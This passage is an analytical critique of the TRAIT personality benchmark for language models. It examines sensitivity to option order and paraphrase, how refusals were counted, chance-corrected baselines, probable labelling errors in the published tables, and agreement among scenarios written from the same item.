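Scores are less sensitive to option order on TRAIT than on Anthropic-Eval in five models, and more sensitive in three. But four of those five models are closely related pairs (two versions of Mistral-7B and two of Tulu 2), so the count overstates the evidence for TRAIT.

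Gemma-2B-it has by far the largest difference between the two tests. When the options were reordered, it changed half of its TRAIT answers but only a tenth of its Anthropic-Eval answers. Under the lettered instruction, it changed only 0.1% of its Anthropic-Eval answers, about 8 of 8,000. It probably gave nearly the same reply to every statement, which is more likely than such a small model answering each one consistently based on its content. A model that always answers "Yes" would show no change when the options are reordered.

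If that explanation is right, Gemma-2B-it makes Anthropic-Eval look better than it should. Without that model, average option-order sensitivity is 29% for TRAIT and 42% for Anthropic-Eval, so the scenarios are substantially less sensitive. But GPT-3.5, the only large commercial model among the eight, was more than twice as consistent on the yes-or-no statements as on the scenarios under both kinds of change. It may have been answering one-sidedly too, but its result is a reason not to assume that scenarios would also help larger models.

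### Why paraphrases did not favour scenarios

The BFI's paraphrase sensitivity is 22.9% and TRAIT's is 24.5%, a difference well within the BFI's margin of error. This suggests that abstract wording isn't the main problem with self-descriptions. If it were, the BFI should be more sensitive to paraphrasing than TRAIT, because a vague statement can suggest a different situation each time it is reworded.

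Two features of the experiment make this comparison less damaging to scenarios than it looks. The first is that the researchers changed much more text in TRAIT, where they rewrote the situation, the question and all four options. In the questionnaires, they rewrote a short statement and left the answers alone. Similar sensitivity despite so much more rewording could count in TRAIT's favour.

The other is that a fixed habit of answering can make a model look stable under paraphrase. If a model always picks the first point on the scale, rewording the statement changes none of its answers, while reversing the scale changes all of them. Some models came close to this. Under the numbered and bare-scale instructions, reversal changed all 44 of the BFI answers given by Mistral-7B-sft and Tulu2-7B. Some of the BFI's stability under paraphrase therefore probably comes from the same habit that makes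 it so unstable under reordering.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. The prompt that produced them specified the same meaning in very different words, and its example turned "I'm talkative" into a sentence about never finding conversation boring. A quiet person who enjoys listening could reject the first and accept the second. Lee and colleagues checked the TRAIT paraphrases with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, which matched 98.3% of the reworded options to the right original among the four in the item, and 98.8% of the reworded questions to the right one among 100. This rules out gross errors, but a paraphrase can be closer to its original than to the alternatives and still differ enough to justify a different answer. Some of the changed answers may therefore have been reasonable.

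### Neutral answers and refusals

Lee and colleagues do not make clear what counted as a changed answer on the five-point tests. They write that they compared the level of each response to make the tests equally susceptible to chance. This works for TRAIT, where every option is High or Low, but they give no rule for a neutral answer or for a move from "Very Accurate" to "Moderately Accurate".

The size of TRAIT's advantage over the BFI depends on what counts as a changed answer on the BFI's five-point scale. A model that answered at random would change 50% of its TRAIT answers between two orders of the options. On the BFI, it would change 80% if the researchers counted every point as a separate answer, and 64% if they grouped the points into agreement, neutrality and disagreement. The BFI's 62.0% is 78% of the random rate under the stricter rule and 97% under the more lenient one, while TRAIT's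 33.5% is 67% of its own random rate. TRAIT is more stable under both rules, but under the stricter one its advantage is much smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

Neutral answers can also make a rating scale look more stable. The middle answer stays in the middle when the scale is reversed, so a model that always chooses "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" has an option-order sensitivity of zero. With the lettered instruction, both GPT-3.5 and Gemma-2B-it had a sensitivity of 0% on the BFI. It is unclear from the published figures whether they described themselves consistently or chose the neutral answer for all 44 items.

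The sensitivity figures apparently neither exclude refused items nor count refusals as a kind of answer. In the refusal measurements, Tulu2-7B refused all 44 BFI statements under the lettered instruction, yet its option-order sensitivity under the same instruction was 65.9%, or 29 of 44 items. Excluding the refusals would have left no items to count, and treating them as matching answers would have given a figure near zero if the model also refused in the reversed order. The sensitivities most likely come from token probabilities, which always yield a choice. If so, the BFI figures include many choices that the model would not have made when writing its own answer.

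### Correcting for one-sided answers

TRAIT's sensitivities are lowest on the Dark Triad, where paraphrase sensitivity is only 16.8%. Models also score very low on these traits, and a model that rejects nearly every manipulative or callous suggestion has little room to give inconsistent answers.

Chance disagreement, which is 2p(1 − p) for two forms of a test with a share p of High answers, measures this effect. For three forms, the model is consistent by chance if it gives three High answers, with probability p³, or three Low ones, with probability (1 − p)³. It therefore fails to agree with probability

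1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, chance disagreement is 50% for two forms and 75% for three. At p = 0.01, which corresponds to a psychopathy score of 1, it is about 2% and 3%. Chance disagreement for three forms is always 1.5 times that for two, so averaging all three sensitivities, as in the last column of the main results, combines measures with different baselines.

Lee and colleagues publish the trait scores that this calculation needs, except that they list OLMo-7B-instruct instead of OLMo-7B-sft. Using OLMo-7B-instruct as a substitute and averaging chance disagreement over models and traits gives the following approximate baselines for TRAIT:

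| Change | Big Five: observed | Big Five: by chance | Dark Triad: observed | Dark Triad: by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 31.6% | 58% | 28.1% | 38% |
| Option order | 33.5% | 39% | 28.2% | 26% |
| Paraphrase | 24.5% | 39% | 16.8% | 26% |

After this correction, the Dark Triad no longer looks more stable. For both groups of traits, paraphrasing changed about two thirds as many answers as chance would. Changing the instructions had a larger effect, relative to chance, on the Dark Triad than on the other group.

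Reordering the Dark Triad options changed slightly more answers than expected by chance. This can happen because the chance rate assumes that the two sets of answers are independent, whereas a preference for a position makes them conflict. A model that always picks A gives opposite answers on every item when the High and Low options swap places. The chance rate is probably a little too low here, because it was calculated from trait scores that average probabilities over two orders, and single answers are likely to be less one-sided. Even so, a small model's answer to a Dark Triad scenario in one order is little help in predicting its answer in the other, beyond the fact that most of its answers are Low.

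The same correction might change the comparison with Anthropic-Eval, whose Dark Triad average of 35.5% looks much worse than TRAIT's 24.4%. If models accepted Anthropic-Eval statements more often than TRAIT's High options, some of that gap would be due to chance. There is no table of Anthropic-Eval scores for these models, so this can't be worked out.

### Stable scores and stable answers

Users of a personality test usually care more about the trait score than about any single answer. Across the three instructions, GPT-4's TRAIT scores were quite stable, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 2.4 points depending on the trait. For example, its openness scores were 56.5, 58.9 and 59.9.

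A trait score can stay nearly the same while many of the answers behind it change. Under the three instructions, Mistral-7B-instruct scored 31.6, 32.0 and 31.5 on extraversion, but across all eight traits its answer changed on 25.9% of the items. Unless extraversion was very unusual, many answers to the extraversion scenarios must have changed too, about as many from High to Low as from Low to High. Because TRAIT has 1,000 scenarios per trait, its scores can be steadier than the BFI's even if individual answers change just as often.

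As in the Gupta experiment, length does not help when an instruction pushes the answers in one direction:

| Model and trait | Lettered | Numbered | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, psychopathy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 28.5 |
| GPT-3.5, neuroticism | 24.2 | 25.8 | 59.2 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct, psychopathy | 8.6 | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| OLMo-7B-instruct, psychopathy | 22.2 | 21.3 | 74.0 |

At least 280 of GPT-3.5's 1,000 psychopathy answers must have changed from Low to High under the third instruction. The most likely cause seems to be the missing request to choose a suggestion. Without it, the text looks less like a user asking for help, and the model may be less likely to reply as a considerate assistant. Greater sensitivity to option order does not explain the increase, because reordering the options changed fewer of GPT-3.5's answers under this instruction (22.6%) than under the lettered one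 (26.1%).

Shifts like these can change which model scores higher on a trait. On extraversion, GPT-3.5 scored 2 points higher than GPT-4 with the lettered instruction, 3 points lower with the numbered one, and 8 points higher with the third, so the two can't be reliably ranked. Their ranking on agreeableness was consistent, with GPT-4 scoring at least 9 points higher under every instruction.

Lee and colleagues did not publish item-level sensitivities for GPT-4, but they compared the distributions of its answers under the three instructions. The distributions hardly changed on TRAIT, whereas they varied on the BFI and the IPIP questionnaire. This supports the claim that scenarios give more stable scores, though the earlier reservation still applies because one of the questionnaire instructions was the bare scale.

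*Personality*, part of the public Inspect Evals collection of language-model tests, includes April 2025 results from a partial rerun of TRAIT, with 1,600 items, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model's eight traits ranked in the same order as in the original experiment, from conscientiousness (highest) to psychopathy (lowest), but the scores often changed. GPT-4's extraversion rose from 35.3 to 45.6, GPT-3.5's neuroticism fell from 36.4 to 25.6, and Claude's agreeableness fell from 86.7 to 76.8.

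Inspect Evals says all the deviations are within two sampling standard errors, but this appears to be wrong. With about 200 items per trait, the standard error of GPT-4's extraversion score is roughly 3.4 points, so its rise of 10.3 points is about three standard errors, and the difference in Claude's agreeableness is about four.

The rerun did not repeat the original procedure exactly, which probably explains some of these differences. The models wrote out a letter, so probabilities were not averaged over two option orders. The researchers shuffled the questions but not the options, and a working option shuffle was added only in April 2026. The items may also have differed, since the sample that Inspect Evals prints has a general remark about the value of beauty where the original item describes the country fair. Such differences are easy to introduce because the public dataset stores the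 question, two High responses and two Low responses in separate fields, which each user has to arrange (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset Card for TRAIT Benchmark*).

The rerun therefore mainly shows how scores change when another team implements the test, not how they change when an identical test is repeated. A model's broad profile stayed the same, but when different teams test two models, a gap of up to 10 points may not reflect any real difference between them.

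### Newer models

No later study appears to have repeated the three sensitivity measurements for TRAIT on models from 2025 or 2026. Tosato and colleagues measured instability in more recent models, but with questionnaires. The scenario figures still come from GPT-3.5 and small open models that are now far behind the best systems.

Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, came close to filling the gap. They gave TRAIT's Dark Triad scenarios to seven newer models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, at temperature 0 and with the options in random order. They did not vary the instruction's wording because the original experiment had found little sensitivity to paraphrasing. This is a weak reason, because a change of instruction moved GPT-3.5's psychopathy score by 28 points.

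The introductions varied the stated purpose of the test. A neutral introduction told the model that its answers were private and that none were right or wrong. Others presented the test as part of a job application or a court assessment. Most models scored lower on machiavellianism and narcissism when the test was for a job at a treatment centre, and most scored higher when it was for a leadership post that involved decisions harmful to employees. An explicit instruction to appear ruthless raised both scores by more than 70 points in most models.

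These results show that newer models' scores on concrete scenarios can still depend strongly on the surrounding text. They are not failures of reliability in the usual sense, because the introductions differed in meaning, and people also present themselves differently to employers.

Popa and colleagues also used a measure that could help future reliability studies. For each change of introduction, they counted the items that went from Low to High, a, and those that went from High to Low, b. From these they calculated an index that simplifies to

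Q = (a − b) / (a + b + 1)

Q is close to 1 or −1 when nearly all the changes go the same way and 0 when they cancel. If 150 of 1,000 answers become High and 50 become Low, the score rises by 10 points and Q is about 0.5. Dividing the 10 points by 0.5 gives 20%, the share of answers that changed. A study that reported both the change in score and Q for reordered or paraphrased items would therefore show how stable the scores and the individual answers are.

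Other researchers have mostly used TRAIT for different purposes, or built on its method:

- *Profile-LLM* (2025) uses it to search for prompts that give a model a chosen personality. It scores each prompt on the original questions and on paraphrases by another model, which makes paraphrase consistency part of the goal. A prompt selected in this way reveals little about how stable the model is without it.
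- *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025) includes TRAIT among its comparison tests, both as multiple choice and with free-text answers. To score a free-text answer, it measures how similar the answer is to each of the four options.
- Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, adapted the method to write open-ended scenarios from other questionnaires. They had to borrow settings for generating the text from another study, because those used for TRAIT were unavailable.

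Later work has repeated the original claim without new measurements. For example, *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for language models, describes TRAIT as addressing the limited validity and reliability of self-assessment tests.

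## Refusals: what scenarios change and what the figures leave out

TRAIT and the self-description tests differ most in how often models decline to answer. When the eight models wrote their own replies, they refused about half of the questionnaire statements but only 3% of the scenarios. The concreteness of the scenarios may not be the reason. Models describe themselves in a questionnaire but advise a user in TRAIT, and that difference alone could explain the drop.

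### How often the models refused

Lee and colleagues measured refusal rates in two settings, which they call open generation and multiple choice. These are the averages over the eight models, in per cent:

| Traits | Test | Open generation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | BFI | 53.9 | 30.8 |
| Big Five | IPIP | 49.5 | 28.1 |
| Big Five | Anthropic-Eval | 41.7 | 17.4 |
| Big Five | TRAIT | 3.1 | 0.0 |
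| Dark Triad | SD-3 | 45.7 | 27.7 |
| Dark Triad | Anthropic-Eval | 40.6 | 14.8 |
| Dark Triad | TRAIT | 3.3 | 0.0 |

They give little detail about how the settings differed, and all their published prompts include answer options or a scale. In their figures, refusals on the self-description tests fell by 18 to 26 points with multiple choice, well beyond the margins of error. This seems to contradict their statement that multiple choice did not significantly reduce the problem.

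The answer format explains much less of the difference in refusals than it did for option-order sensitivity. In open generation, the refusal rate for Anthropic-Eval's yes-or-no statements was only 12 points below the BFI's, and TRAIT's was another 39 points lower. Test length can't explain the gap, because a longer test doesn't change the share of items a model refuses.

Objectionable content doesn't seem to be the main cause of refusals. Models refused slightly fewer items on the SD-3, which has statements about manipulation and revenge, than on the BFI, which has statements about being talkative or original.

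### What counted as a refusal

Lee and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it contained the label or full text of an option. If it contained neither, they checked it against a list of about 30 stock phrases, such as "I do not have personal preferences" and "I cannot provide", and counted it as a refusal only if it began with one of them.

This method can miss refusals that are worded differently. One of the four printed examples of refusals, from GPT-4, begins "I do not have a personal statement", which matches no phrase on the list. Another phrase on the list starts in the middle of a sentence ("as it is not appropriate..."), so few replies could begin with it. The search for an option can also go wrong, because a refusal such as "None of the options from A to E applies to me" contains two labels.

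Some replies are neither refusals nor usable answers. A model asked how to make the most of the country fair might suggest arriving early and bringing cash. That reply contains no label, option text or phrase from the list, so it apparently would not count as a refusal, but it can't be scored for openness. This is more likely to happen with scenarios, because a model asked for help can always give its own advice. TRAIT's 3% is therefore the rate of recognised refusals, and the rate of missing answers could be higher. No one has published a count of such replies.

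Some replies that aren't refusals could also be counted as refusals. The list includes "I'm sorry," with a comma, so a reply that begins "I'm sorry, that sounds difficult" and then gives advice would count as a refusal unless it also named an option.

### Differences between models and instructions

The averages combine models that refused nearly everything with models that refused nothing. The table gives refusal rates as percentages. The BFI columns are for the three instructions described earlier, the Anthropic-Eval column averages its three instructions, and the TRAIT column is for the lettered instruction only. TRAIT's refusal rate was zero for every model under the other two instructions.

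| Model | BFI, lettered | BFI, numbered | BFI, bare scale | Anthropic-Eval | TRAIT, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 86.4 | 65.9 | 20.5 | 26.5 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B-sft | 81.8 | 79.5 | 88.6 | 51.5 | 28.6 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 29.5 | 50.4 | 2.4 |
| Tulu2-7B | 100.0 | 54.5 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 7.2 |
| Tulu2-7B-DPO | 100.0 | 97.7 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 19.3 |
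| Gemma-2B-it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 42.1 | 6.4 |
| OLMo-7B-sft | 97.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.3 |

GPT-3.5 answered every BFI statement, so using scenarios could not reduce its refusals. Tulu2-7B refused all 44 statements under the lettered instruction but only 5 under the bare scale. OLMo-7B-sft refused 43 statements under the lettered instruction and none under the numbered one.

The wording of the instructions probably explains part of this. Under the numbered instruction, models are told to answer even if they are unsure, and under the bare scale they can reply only with numbers. Average BFI refusals fall from 69% with the lettered instruction to 49% with the numbered one and 31% with the bare scale. So for some models, a firmer instruction removes most refusals without any scenarios. But Mistral-7B-sft and Tulu2-7B-DPO refused at least 79% of the statements under every instruction. The bare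 scale also produced the BFI's worst option-order sensitivity.

Models refused about 8% of TRAIT's scenarios on average under the lettered instruction, and Mistral-7B-sft refused more than a quarter. The overall refusal rate is only 3% because the other two instructions produced no refusals.

The published numbers contain some inconsistencies. Lee and colleagues report an overall BFI refusal rate of 53.9%, but the rates for individual models average 50%. They also describe Mistral-7B-sft as refusing the BFI completely and Mistral-7B-instruct as refusing very little, and neither description matches their table. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between the tests. Averaged over the three instructions, the refusal rate was 47 percentage points higher on the BFI than on TRAIT. Treating the eight models as the sample gives a 95% margin of about 28 points, so the gap is unlikely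 to be due to the choice of models, even though two of them show no gap.

### Questions about the model and requests for advice

The four printed examples suggest why self-descriptions lead to so many refusals. Given the SD-3 statement about being mean to others, Tulu2-7B-DPO replied, "As an AI, I do not have personal experiences", and concluded that it could not be mean or have any personal traits. It refused because the statement assumes the model has a life to describe. Only one of the four refusals was about the content of the statement. In that case, Llama3-8B-instruct declined to provide a statement promoting dishonesty, although it could have answered "No".

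In a TRAIT scenario, the model only gives advice, so it can recommend the craft workshop without implying that it has ever been to a fair.

The two Tulu 2 models give some indirect support to this explanation. Tulu2-7B-DPO is Tulu2-7B after preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. After this stage, the model's average refusal rate on the BFI rose from 55% to 98%, yet none of its eight TRAIT scores changed by more than 3 points. Training can evidently change how a model talks about itself without much changing the advice it selects.

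The drop in refusals may therefore come from who the question is about. To separate this from concreteness, researchers would need four versions of each item, all with the same instruction and number of options:

| | About the model | Advice to a user |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Are you talkative or quiet? | Is it better for me to be talkative or quiet? |
| Concrete | A user greets you and asks a simple question. Do you answer briefly or start a conversation? | A stranger on my train says hello. Should I answer briefly or start a conversation? |

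The existing comparison covers only abstract questions about the model and concrete requests for advice. If concreteness prevents refusals, models should also answer concrete questions about themselves. If the subject of the question matters more, they should refuse questions about themselves and answer requests for advice, whether abstract or concrete. No experiment appears to have compared all four combinations.

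The concrete question about the model would have to describe something a chatbot could do. "You are at a country fair" might cause more refusals than "You are original" because a model can respond that it has no body. Giving the model a human character to play would not solve the problem, because the character would have a body and a life, which removes the reason to refuse.

Asking for advice may also change what the score measures. In one TRAIT scenario for extraversion, a lonely user asks whether to attend a dating event, and GPT-4 recommends going. A very reserved person could give the same advice, because it suits the user. Lee and colleagues note that models trained as assistants have profiles similar to what people want in a teaching assistant, with high agreeableness and conscientiousness. They take this as a sign that training shapes a model's personality, but the same profiles would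 be expected if the test mainly measured how well a model gives advice.

### How refusals distort a trait score

Refusals can shift a model's trait score systematically up or down, because they are unlikely to be random. For example, a model that denies having emotions will probably refuse statements about enthusiasm more often than statements about how much it talks. Random refusals would make the score less precise but would not shift it in a particular direction.

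Suppose an extraversion questionnaire has five statements about feelings and five about conversation, each rated from 1 to 5. When a model answers, it rates statements about feelings 2 and statements about conversation 4. If it answers all ten, its mean is 3, or 50% of the scale. If it refuses to rate four of the statements about feelings, the mean of the remaining six is (5 × 4 + 2) / 6 = 3.67, or 67%.

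The score has risen by 17 points although none of the ratings changed. It now mostly measures how the model converses, which is only part of extraversion. The remaining answers also agree with one another more than the full set would, so the missing data may make the test look more consistent.

A second instruction that gets the model to answer everything would bring the score back to 50%. Researchers might then conclude that the model's ratings depend on the instruction, when the instruction changes only how often it answers. Something similar could happen with Tulu2-7B, because a BFI profile based on its written replies would use 20 statements under the numbered instruction and 39 under the bare scale.

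The refusal rate limits how far the score could be from its value on the full test. If a model refuses a share r of the items and scores s per cent on the rest, its score on all the items must lie between

(1 − r)s and (1 − r)s + 100r

The lower limit assumes the lowest possible answer to every refused item, and the upper limit assumes the highest. In the example, r is 0.4 and s is 67, so the full score is between 40 and 80. The width of this range in points always equals the refusal rate in per cent. At the BFI's average rate it is 54 points, and at TRAIT's it is 3. This narrower range is the strongest argument in the refusal data for using scenarios. It holds whatever caused the difference in refusal rates, provided that the replies counted as answers are usable.

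The ways of filling the gaps left by refusals also have problems. Counting each refusal as a neutral answer would give the model in the example a score of 60%, but a refusal is not evidence of average extraversion. Token-probability scoring hides the refusal. Suppose a model's reply to "You are talkative" would begin with "As", the start of "As an AI", 96% of the time. The label "A", which stands for "Very Accurate", has a probability of 2%, and the other four labels share the remaining 2%. The researchers compare only the labels, so they would record "Very Accurate", the highest possible rating. They would get the same result on every run, even though the model would nearly always decline to answer.

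### Newer models

More recent models also seem to refuse few scenarios. When Popa and colleagues tested models with TRAIT's Dark Triad scenarios, refused or filtered replies were typically below 2% under the neutral introduction and under those that only implied what kind of answer would help. Several of these introductions presented the test as a psychological assessment of the model itself, but the models still answered, perhaps because each item still asked for advice.

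Explicit instructions to fake a bad impression caused more refusals in some models. One such instruction told the model to simulate severe psychological impairment so that a court would order treatment instead of punishment. GPT-4.1's rates of missing replies ranged from 37.4% to 61.1%, and the missing replies were concentrated in this court condition. Grok 4.3's rates in the same condition ranged from 7.5% to 20.9%. Qwen 2.5's rate reached 12.0% on psychopathy, but for most other models and traits the rate stayed below 3%. Popa and colleagues suspect that the instruction activated safety mechanisms in GPT-4.1. They count omitted and filtered replies together, so a provider's content filter may have blocked some of the missing replies.

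These refusals have a different cause from those on the BFI, since the model is presumably objecting to the deception, but they distort scores in the same way. GPT-4.1's valid answers showed some of the largest increases in Dark Triad scores. Because 61% of its replies are missing, its score on the full set of scenarios could lie anywhere in a range 61 points wide. If it mostly refused scenarios in which it would otherwise have chosen a Low option, the valid answers exaggerate the increase.

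This experiment had no self-description items, so it cannot show whether the gap persists. The questionnaire study by Jung and colleagues includes models as recent as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cannot show this either. Because many of their statements concern sexism and racism, they added strict instructions to keep refusals down, so we can't tell from their results how often the models would otherwise have declined. They also took the chosen number from the written reply, citing evidence that written answers are more reliable than first-token probabilities. They suggest that direct questions about opinions can trigger safety guardrails that stay inactive when a model writes a reference letter. To find out whether scenarios still have an advantage, researchers would have to give current models both kinds of item without strict instructions and count every reply they could not score.

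## Agreement across scenarios written from the same item

TRAIT has five scenarios written from each description, such as a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. If the five measure the same thing, a model that gives the High answer in one should tend to give it in the other four. The published results show almost no such tendency, since scenarios written from the same description agree about as often as any two scenarios for the same trait. The trait scores can still be precise, because each is an average over 1,000 scenarios.

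### GPT-4 on five extraversion scenarios

Lee and colleagues print GPT-4's choices for one extraversion description:

| What the user asks | GPT-4's choice | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to go to a show when a project is due | Stay at home and work on the project | Low |
| Whether to go to a dating event to find a partner quickly | Definitely go | High |
| Whether to start a petition that might upset influential people | Gather information, then approach community leaders privately | Low |
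| Whether to start a recycling campaign that might annoy colleagues | Send colleagues a clear, informative email | Low |
| Whether to talk at length about personal achievements at a gathering | Ask about other people's experiences first | Low |

The keys are not printed, but the first two options in each scenario are plainly the more outgoing ones, so one answer counts as High and four as Low. This is typical for GPT-4. Its extraversion score was 33.7 with the lettered instruction, so if its answers were independent, about a third of its sets would contain exactly one High answer.

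As with the dating event, the other choices suit the user's situation and are weak evidence of how outgoing the adviser is. Going to the show would take up the user's time before a deadline, and the petition and the campaign might annoy people.

The wording of the options may also have contributed. In four of the five scenarios a High option begins with "Definitely", and in all five a Low option begins with "Consider". A model that tends to choose cautiously worded options would lean towards Low in all five, whatever it recommends about meeting people.

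Some of GPT-4's choices in an agreeableness set are harder to explain by the situation. When a user was going to an emotional play with a reserved companion, GPT-4 recommended warning the companion and leaving them to deal with it, although a gentler option was to share feelings after the play. When another user wanted to tell a close friend how they felt about them, GPT-4 chose a relaxed meeting where the friend would be comfortable. Its agreeableness score was 85, so blunt advice is unusual for it, and nothing about the play seems to require bluntness.

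### How often five answers agree

A set of five answers can be unanimous, split 4–1 or split 3–2. Lee and colleagues report how often each happened, averaged over eight models. The figures are percentages of descriptions:

| Trait, as labelled | Unanimous | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 11.7 | 36.4 | 51.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 46.4 | 34.7 | 19.0 |
| Extraversion | 13.9 | 32.9 | 53.1 |
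| Neuroticism | 19.4 | 35.5 | 45.1 |
| Openness | 24.9 | 37.7 | 37.4 |
| Psychopathy | 28.1 | 37.6 | 34.3 |
| Machiavellianism | 42.6 | 30.3 | 27.1 |
| Narcissism | 61.2 | 22.2 | 16.6 |

They conclude from the many 3–2 splits that a model's personality depends heavily on the situation. They contrast agreeableness and extraversion, where over half the sets split 3–2, with narcissism, where 61.2% of the sets are unanimous.

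These percentages need a baseline, because a one-sided model will often be unanimous by chance. If a model gives the High answer with probability p, independently in each scenario, the chance of five matching answers is

p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵

| Share of High answers | Unanimous | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| 70% (or 30%) | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| 90% (or 10%) | 59% | 33% | 8% |

A model that leans one way in 90% of its answers would answer all five scenarios the same way for 59% of descriptions, even if the descriptions had no influence on its answers. A unanimity rate of 61.2% could therefore result from a strong overall lean alone. A rate of 53.1% for 3–2 splits is lower than the 63% expected from a model with no lean.

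### Probable errors in the published labels

A fair comparison uses each model's own trait scores. Calculating the chance of unanimity from the scores under the lettered instruction, and averaging over the eight models, gives figures that fit the published ones poorly under the published labels. They fit well if the labels are in the wrong order:

| Published label | Published unanimity | Expected for that trait | Probable trait | Expected for the probable trait |
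|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 11.7% | 18.8% | Openness | 10.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 46.4% | 50.2% | Conscientiousness | 50.2% |
| Extraversion | 13.9% | 10.1% | Extraversion | 10.1% |
| Neuroticism | 19.4% | 23.3% | Agreeableness | 18.8% |
| Openness | 24.9% | 10.5% | Neuroticism | 23.3% |
| Psychopathy | 28.1% | 60.5% | Machiavellianism | 32.0% |
| Machiavellianism | 42.6% | 32.0% | Narcissism | 40.9% |
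| Narcissism | 61.2% | 40.9% | Psychopathy | 60.5% |

The observed and expected values differ by an average of 12 points with the published labels and about 2 with the probable ones. The probable order is also the order of the traits in another figure in the same paper, so the numbers may have been pasted under a different set of headings. The version Lee and colleagues published at NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference, has the same values under the same labels.

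If this is right, the 51.9% figure for 3–2 splits is for openness, and the 61.2% figure for unanimity is for psychopathy. That would make more sense, because several of the models almost never choose a psychopathic option.

The detailed results for individual models have a more obvious problem. They list no unanimous psychopathy sets for GPT-4, but its psychopathy score of 0.3 reflects only three High answers. Those answers can fall in at most three of the 200 sets, so at least 197 sets (98.5%) must be unanimously Low.

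GPT-4's results include 98.5, but in the narcissism row, under the heading for 3–2 splits. GPT-3.5's psychopathy score of 0.4 requires at least 98.0% unanimity, and 98.0 also appears in its narcissism row under 3–2 splits.

The column headings seem to be wrong as well as the trait labels. The rows make sense if the first column counts sets with four or five High answers, the second counts sets with exactly one High answer, and the third counts everything else. An all-Low set would then be counted among the 3–2 splits. On this reading, GPT-4's conscientiousness score of 93.9 would give about 97%, 0% and 3%, and the table has 95%, 0.5% and 4.5%. The conflict remains in the latest version of the preprint, so the detailed percentages shouldn't be used as they stand.

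### Siblings compared with paraphrases

Unanimity is a crude measure because it treats 4–1 and 3–2 splits alike. The share of sibling pairs that disagree uses all the information. Five scenarios form ten pairs. Four of the pairs disagree in a 4–1 split and six disagree in a 3–2 split, so

disagreement = 0.4 × (share of 4–1 sets) + 0.6 × (share of 3–2 sets)

For extraversion this is 0.4 × 32.9 + 0.6 × 53.1, or 45%. Averaging over traits gives a comparison with two figures from earlier in the TRAIT experiment, paraphrase sensitivity and chance disagreement:

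| Pair of answers | Big Five | Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Same scenario, original and paraphrase | 24.5% | 16.8% |
| Two scenarios from the same description | 39.0% | 27.6% |
| Independent answers with the same overall lean | 39.3% | 27.1% |

The probable labelling errors don't affect this comparison, because they only exchange traits within the Big Five and within the Dark Triad.

A model's answers to scenarios written from the same item disagree almost exactly as often as independent answers would. Once we know the model's general lean on the trait, a High answer to one scenario therefore doesn't help predict its answers to the others. If the answers had a correlation of 0.3, they would disagree 30% less often than chance, or about 27% of the time on the Big Five instead of 39%.

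For single traits, the same calculation gives correlations from about −0.10 for conscientiousness to 0.04 for extraversion. The negative values probably mean that the trait scores and the five-answer sets come from slightly different runs, so these estimates could easily be off by several hundredths. Even so, a correlation as high as 0.3 is unlikely.

Answers agree much more often across paraphrases of one scenario than across different scenarios written from the same item. The two rows come from different groups of models (only GPT-3.5 and a few others are clearly in both), but the gap is large. A model's answer seems to depend on the particular scenario and options, and very little on the item they were written from.

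### Sensible advice or poor measurement

Lee and colleagues see variation between scenarios written from the same item as natural, since people also behave differently in different situations. An extravert may talk freely at a party and keep quiet in a library. On this view, a good personality test should sample many situations, and identical answers across all of them would be suspicious.

The same results could also mean that the scenarios don't measure a single trait. GPT-4 wrote the situation and the options separately for each scenario, so the High option may be sensible in one scenario and reckless in another. A model that always picks the most helpful advice would give a mix of High and Low answers that has little to do with extraversion.

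Telling the two explanations apart requires some idea of how each situation should affect the answer, which human respondents can supply. Sibling agreement alone isn't enough, and paraphrase results don't help because both explanations predict that a model will give similar answers to the same scenario in different words.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected human answers for STAR (Situational Testing of Advisory Recommendations), a scenario test covering empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They took 260 statements from established questionnaires and removed those that could not sensibly become advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", which left 155.

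They then reworded each statement as a tendency in giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a tendency to recommend that people who are upset at someone try to put themselves in that person's shoes. This removes an ambiguity that could cause scenarios written from the same statement to disagree. Suppose a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. A model that puts itself in another's shoes might think of the user, who needs the sleep, or of the friend, who needs the help, and either answer could count as empathetic.

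The researchers derived 16 scenarios from each statement, 2,480 in all, each with two opposing actions. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted as a genuine dilemma with a clear link to the statement. Ten other people then chose the better action in each. The abstract's figure of 23,000 scenarios is probably an error, though it is close to the number of human choices.

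The checking removed 9% of the scenarios. The human check on 200 TRAIT items was narrower, covering only whether options were High or Low. If 9% of TRAIT's scenarios had similar faults, about 37% of its sets of five would contain at least one faulty scenario. Such faults could account for some of the disagreement between sibling scenarios, though there is no direct evidence that TRAIT's fault rate is this high.

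### What human consensus can show

The table shows how human answers can distinguish models that sibling agreement can't. The numbers are invented:

| Scenario | People choosing High | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | High | Low | High |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | High | Low | High |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | Low | High | High |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | Low | High | High |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | Low | High | High |

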